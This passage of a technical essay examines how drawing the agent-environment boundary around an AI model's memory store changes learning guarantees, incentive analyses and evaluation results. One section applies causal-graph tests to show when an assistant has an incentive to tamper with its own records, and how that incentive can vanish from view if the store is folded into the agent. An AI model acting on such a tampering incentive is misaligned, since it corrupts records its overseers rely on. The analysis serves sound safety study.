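Jiang shows that the boundary can also change what a theorem guarantees. Suppose a learner has one possible action, which earns 1 in one situation and 0 in another, and the situations are equally likely. The learner predicts a reward of 0.5 in both. If the situations are separate states, each prediction is wrong by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. But if a processing step makes the situations look alike, and we count that step as part of the environment, there is only one state, with an expected reward of 0.5, and the prediction has no error.

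With unlimited data, a standard theorem guarantees the learner a reward of at least:

best possible reward − 2√(C × squared error)

Here C reflects how well the data cover the possible actions, and it equals 1 in this example. The guarantee is 0.5 if there is one state and 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 if there are two. The second guarantee is uninformative because rewards are never negative. The learner's average reward is 0.5 in both cases. An assistant would be in this situation if its search program returned the same passage from two different stores. The guarantee would then depend on whether we counted the program as part of the agent.

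Jiang solves this by stating the theorem's assumptions so that they don't depend on the boundary. They may refer to states and actions only through the learner's predictions, averaged over data that the system would naturally produce. For any piece of data, the learner predicts the same number wherever we draw the boundary. Jiang requires the average prediction to match the average reward under every policy the learner might adopt, rather than requiring a correct prediction in every state, and adds a technical condition on the squared error. The constant prediction of 0.5 meets these requirements, so the guarantee is 0.5 with either boundary. Jiang extends the method to a standard algorithm for tasks with many steps, but doesn't recommend abandoning the older kind of analysis, which is mathematically easier.

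Even the best policy can change with the boundary. If we counted every random number a program will ever draw as part of the state, the best policy for guessing a simulated coin toss would always be right, instead of half the time. No real player can see those numbers, which is a good reason not to judge players by that standard. This is further evidence that the choice of boundary isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't help us decide which side of the boundary the store belongs on, because the system can read the store's contents.

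Boundaries also matter in practice when they determine what a learner receives. Jiang proves that an expert's demonstrations can be useless to a learner who sees less than the expert. Suppose we train a model without a store on transcripts of the assistant that has the bit. The same question has the answer 0 in half of the transcripts and 1 in the other half, so the model can't learn to do better than guessing. But these two systems have different inputs, so we have done more than redescribe one of them.

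Tests that return a system to an earlier state need similar care. Jiang notes that copying a computer's entire memory and replaying the same observations are different kinds of reset. If we restore the assistant's store and ask about the bit again, we get the same answer every time, but if we repeat only the question, using stores from many separate trials, half of the answers will be 0. Anyone measuring the assistant's consistency has to say which kind of reset they mean.

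### Incentives to control the store

A boundary can also determine which questions we can ask about an agent's incentives. *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, analyses causal graphs that contain one decision and a utility. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can influence its utility through X. The graph allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility.

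No published source applies this test to the task with the bit, but we can do so by treating the choice of what to write as the decision D and using a fixed reader that repeats whatever is in the store M. If B is the original bit, the graph is B → D → M → A → U, with another arrow from B to U because the correct answer depends on the bit. The path from D to U runs through M, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the store.

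*Agent Incentives* also defines the value of control, which is positive if the agent could achieve more by setting X directly. If the store is perfectly reliable, this value is zero. If the store flips 10% of the bits, the best score is 0.9. Setting the store's contents directly would raise the score to 1, so the value of control is 0.1.

If we put the store inside the agent, we can combine writing, storing and answering into a single policy that maps the bit in the first turn to an answer in the second. The graph becomes B → A → U, again with an arrow from B to U, and A is the decision. Since M is no longer in the graph, we can't ask whether the agent has an incentive to control it. An analyst looking for reasons an assistant might tamper with its records would find none in this graph, even though the assistant writes the same records as before.

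Keeping M in the graph and labelling it as part of the agent would avoid this problem, because the path through M, and so the incentive, would remain. The test's result depends on whether the store has its own variable, and the boundary affects it only because people tend to leave an agent's internal parts out of the graph.

The choice of decision matters too. If the decision is what to answer in the second turn, the agent can't control the store's earlier contents. Instead, it has a response incentive, meaning its best answer depends on those contents. The graphical tests cover only one decision at a time, so they can't treat both writing and answering as decisions.

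### How much memory the surroundings can replace

Martin and colleagues measure how far an agent's surroundings can substitute for its internal memory, which may seem closer to membership. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some different observation occurred earlier. For example, a reader who sees a page folded to mark a place knows that the page was once unfolded.

They prove that if a history contains an artifact, we can remove the earlier observation without losing any information about the next one. Write H for the full history, H′ for the shortened one, Oₜ₊₁ for the next observation and O′ for the one we removed. Then:

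I(Oₜ₊₁ ; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁ ; H′) + I(Oₜ₊₁ ; O′ | H′)

The last term is zero, because the artifact is still in H′ and already tells us what O′ was.

In the task with the bit, a retrieved 1 is an artifact of having seen a 1 if the store is private and never makes a mistake. If a colleague can edit the store, or if it makes even one error in a million, a retrieved 1 no longer guarantees that a 1 was seen, and the definition doesn't apply. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that some readers will see the requirement of certainty as a limitation, and leave partial information to future work.

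In the experiments, an agent passes the test for externalised memory if it receives at least as much reward with artifacts as a larger agent of the same design receives without them. The table shows the average total reward over 30 runs for the simple learning agents on the grid.

| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path visible | Agent leaves a fading trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
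| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

The path seems to have replaced more than 48 weights per action, not at most 48, as Martin and colleagues conclude from comparing 16 weights with the path to 64 without it. With 64 weights and no path, the agent collected less than a third as much reward as it did with 16 weights and the path. With 256 weights and no path, it caught up.

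The shortest path also shows the agent a route it hasn't yet discovered, so it is more than a record of the past. The fading trail is a better comparison for a store the assistant writes to, because the agent's own movements create it. The trail's benefits were much smaller, and met the researchers' statistical test only for the agent with 256 weights.

The simple agents with fewer weights also saw a smaller part of the image, which further complicates the comparison. Martin and colleagues tested neural networks that all saw the same image, and the path usually helped them too. For example, the reward of a two-layer network with 16 units per layer rose from 3,734 to 4,191.

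There is similar evidence for language models. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) varied model size, the amount of training text and the size of the retrieval store. On seven of nine benchmarks, the fitted curves indicate that retrieval helps smaller models more. A store with as many tokens as the model had parameters typically gave 91% of the largest gain. But which models benefit more depends on the measure. When the models had to choose between competing answers, retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more for smaller models, but improved accuracy more for larger ones.

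Engineers can learn from these experiments when a store can replace a larger model. The experiments don't show whether the store is part of the agent, because the researchers decided what counted as internal capacity before they measured it. If we counted the path's pixels as part of the agent, the same runs would show a larger agent that externalised nothing. The measure also includes things few people would call part of an agent. Some agents met the test with a random path or a set of geometric landmarks, neither of which they could change.

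### Agents inside their environment

Reinforcement learning's division into agent and environment is a simplification, since real agents are made of the same material as their surroundings. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) treat an agent as a small machine running inside a larger computation, which is its environment. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. To predict a cell's colour two steps ahead, we also need the 24 cells around it, so its boundary grows with the time scale.

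If a machine's listed inputs include everything outside it that affects its internal state over the chosen period, the machine is provably equivalent to an agent with memory in a partly hidden environment. This limits how we can describe the assistant. If only the model is inside the boundary, its inputs must include the retrieved passage. If a shared store is also inside, the inputs must include other people's edits to it. Leaving out those edits makes the description wrong, not just a different frame. The equivalence holds for either boundary once we list the right inputs.

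Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that the size of an agent's internal state limits its capacity. In the task with the bit, the agent carries one bit between turns if the store is inside the boundary and nothing if it is outside. Neither the definition of a Markov blanket nor the formalism of reinforcement learning identifies which side is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function from past events to actions, and an environment as a function from past events to observations. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" therefore turns the agent into the environment and the environment into the agent.

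### What stays the same

The table separates the quantities that change with the boundary from those that don't, using the task with the bit.

| Quantity | Store outside | Store inside |
|---|---|---|
| Best score of a memoryless policy | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of answering 0, given only the current observation | 1 or 0 | 0.5 |
| Memory the agent carries between turns | None | 1 bit |
| Incentive to control the store, if writing is the decision | Yes | No answer if the graph omits the store |
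| Best score of a policy that uses all past observations | 1 | 1 |
| Actual score | 1 | 1 |
| Score if someone flips the stored bit | 0 | 0 |
| Score if someone disconnects the store and the model guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The actual score doesn't depend on the boundary because, as Jiang explains, we can estimate it by running the system many times and averaging the rewards, without saying which parts are the agent. The same is true of the last two rows, where we intervene on the store and then run the system. We might describe flipping the bit as deceiving the agent if the store is outside the boundary, or as damaging its memory if the store is inside, but the assistant gives the same wrong answer either way.

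The choice of words can still affect who or what is blamed for errors. Suppose a colleague's faulty program flips the stored bit in 10% of trials, so the system scores 0.9. If the store counts as outside the agent, the agent repeats what it observes and no memoryless policy could do better, so its shortfall from the best possible score is zero. If the store counts as inside, an agent with a more reliable memory could score 1, so the shortfall is 0.1. Two evaluators could read the same transcripts, and one could report that the agent made no mistakes while the other reported that it was wrong one time in ten. They would agree if they reported the system's score, which components were running, and who could edit the store.
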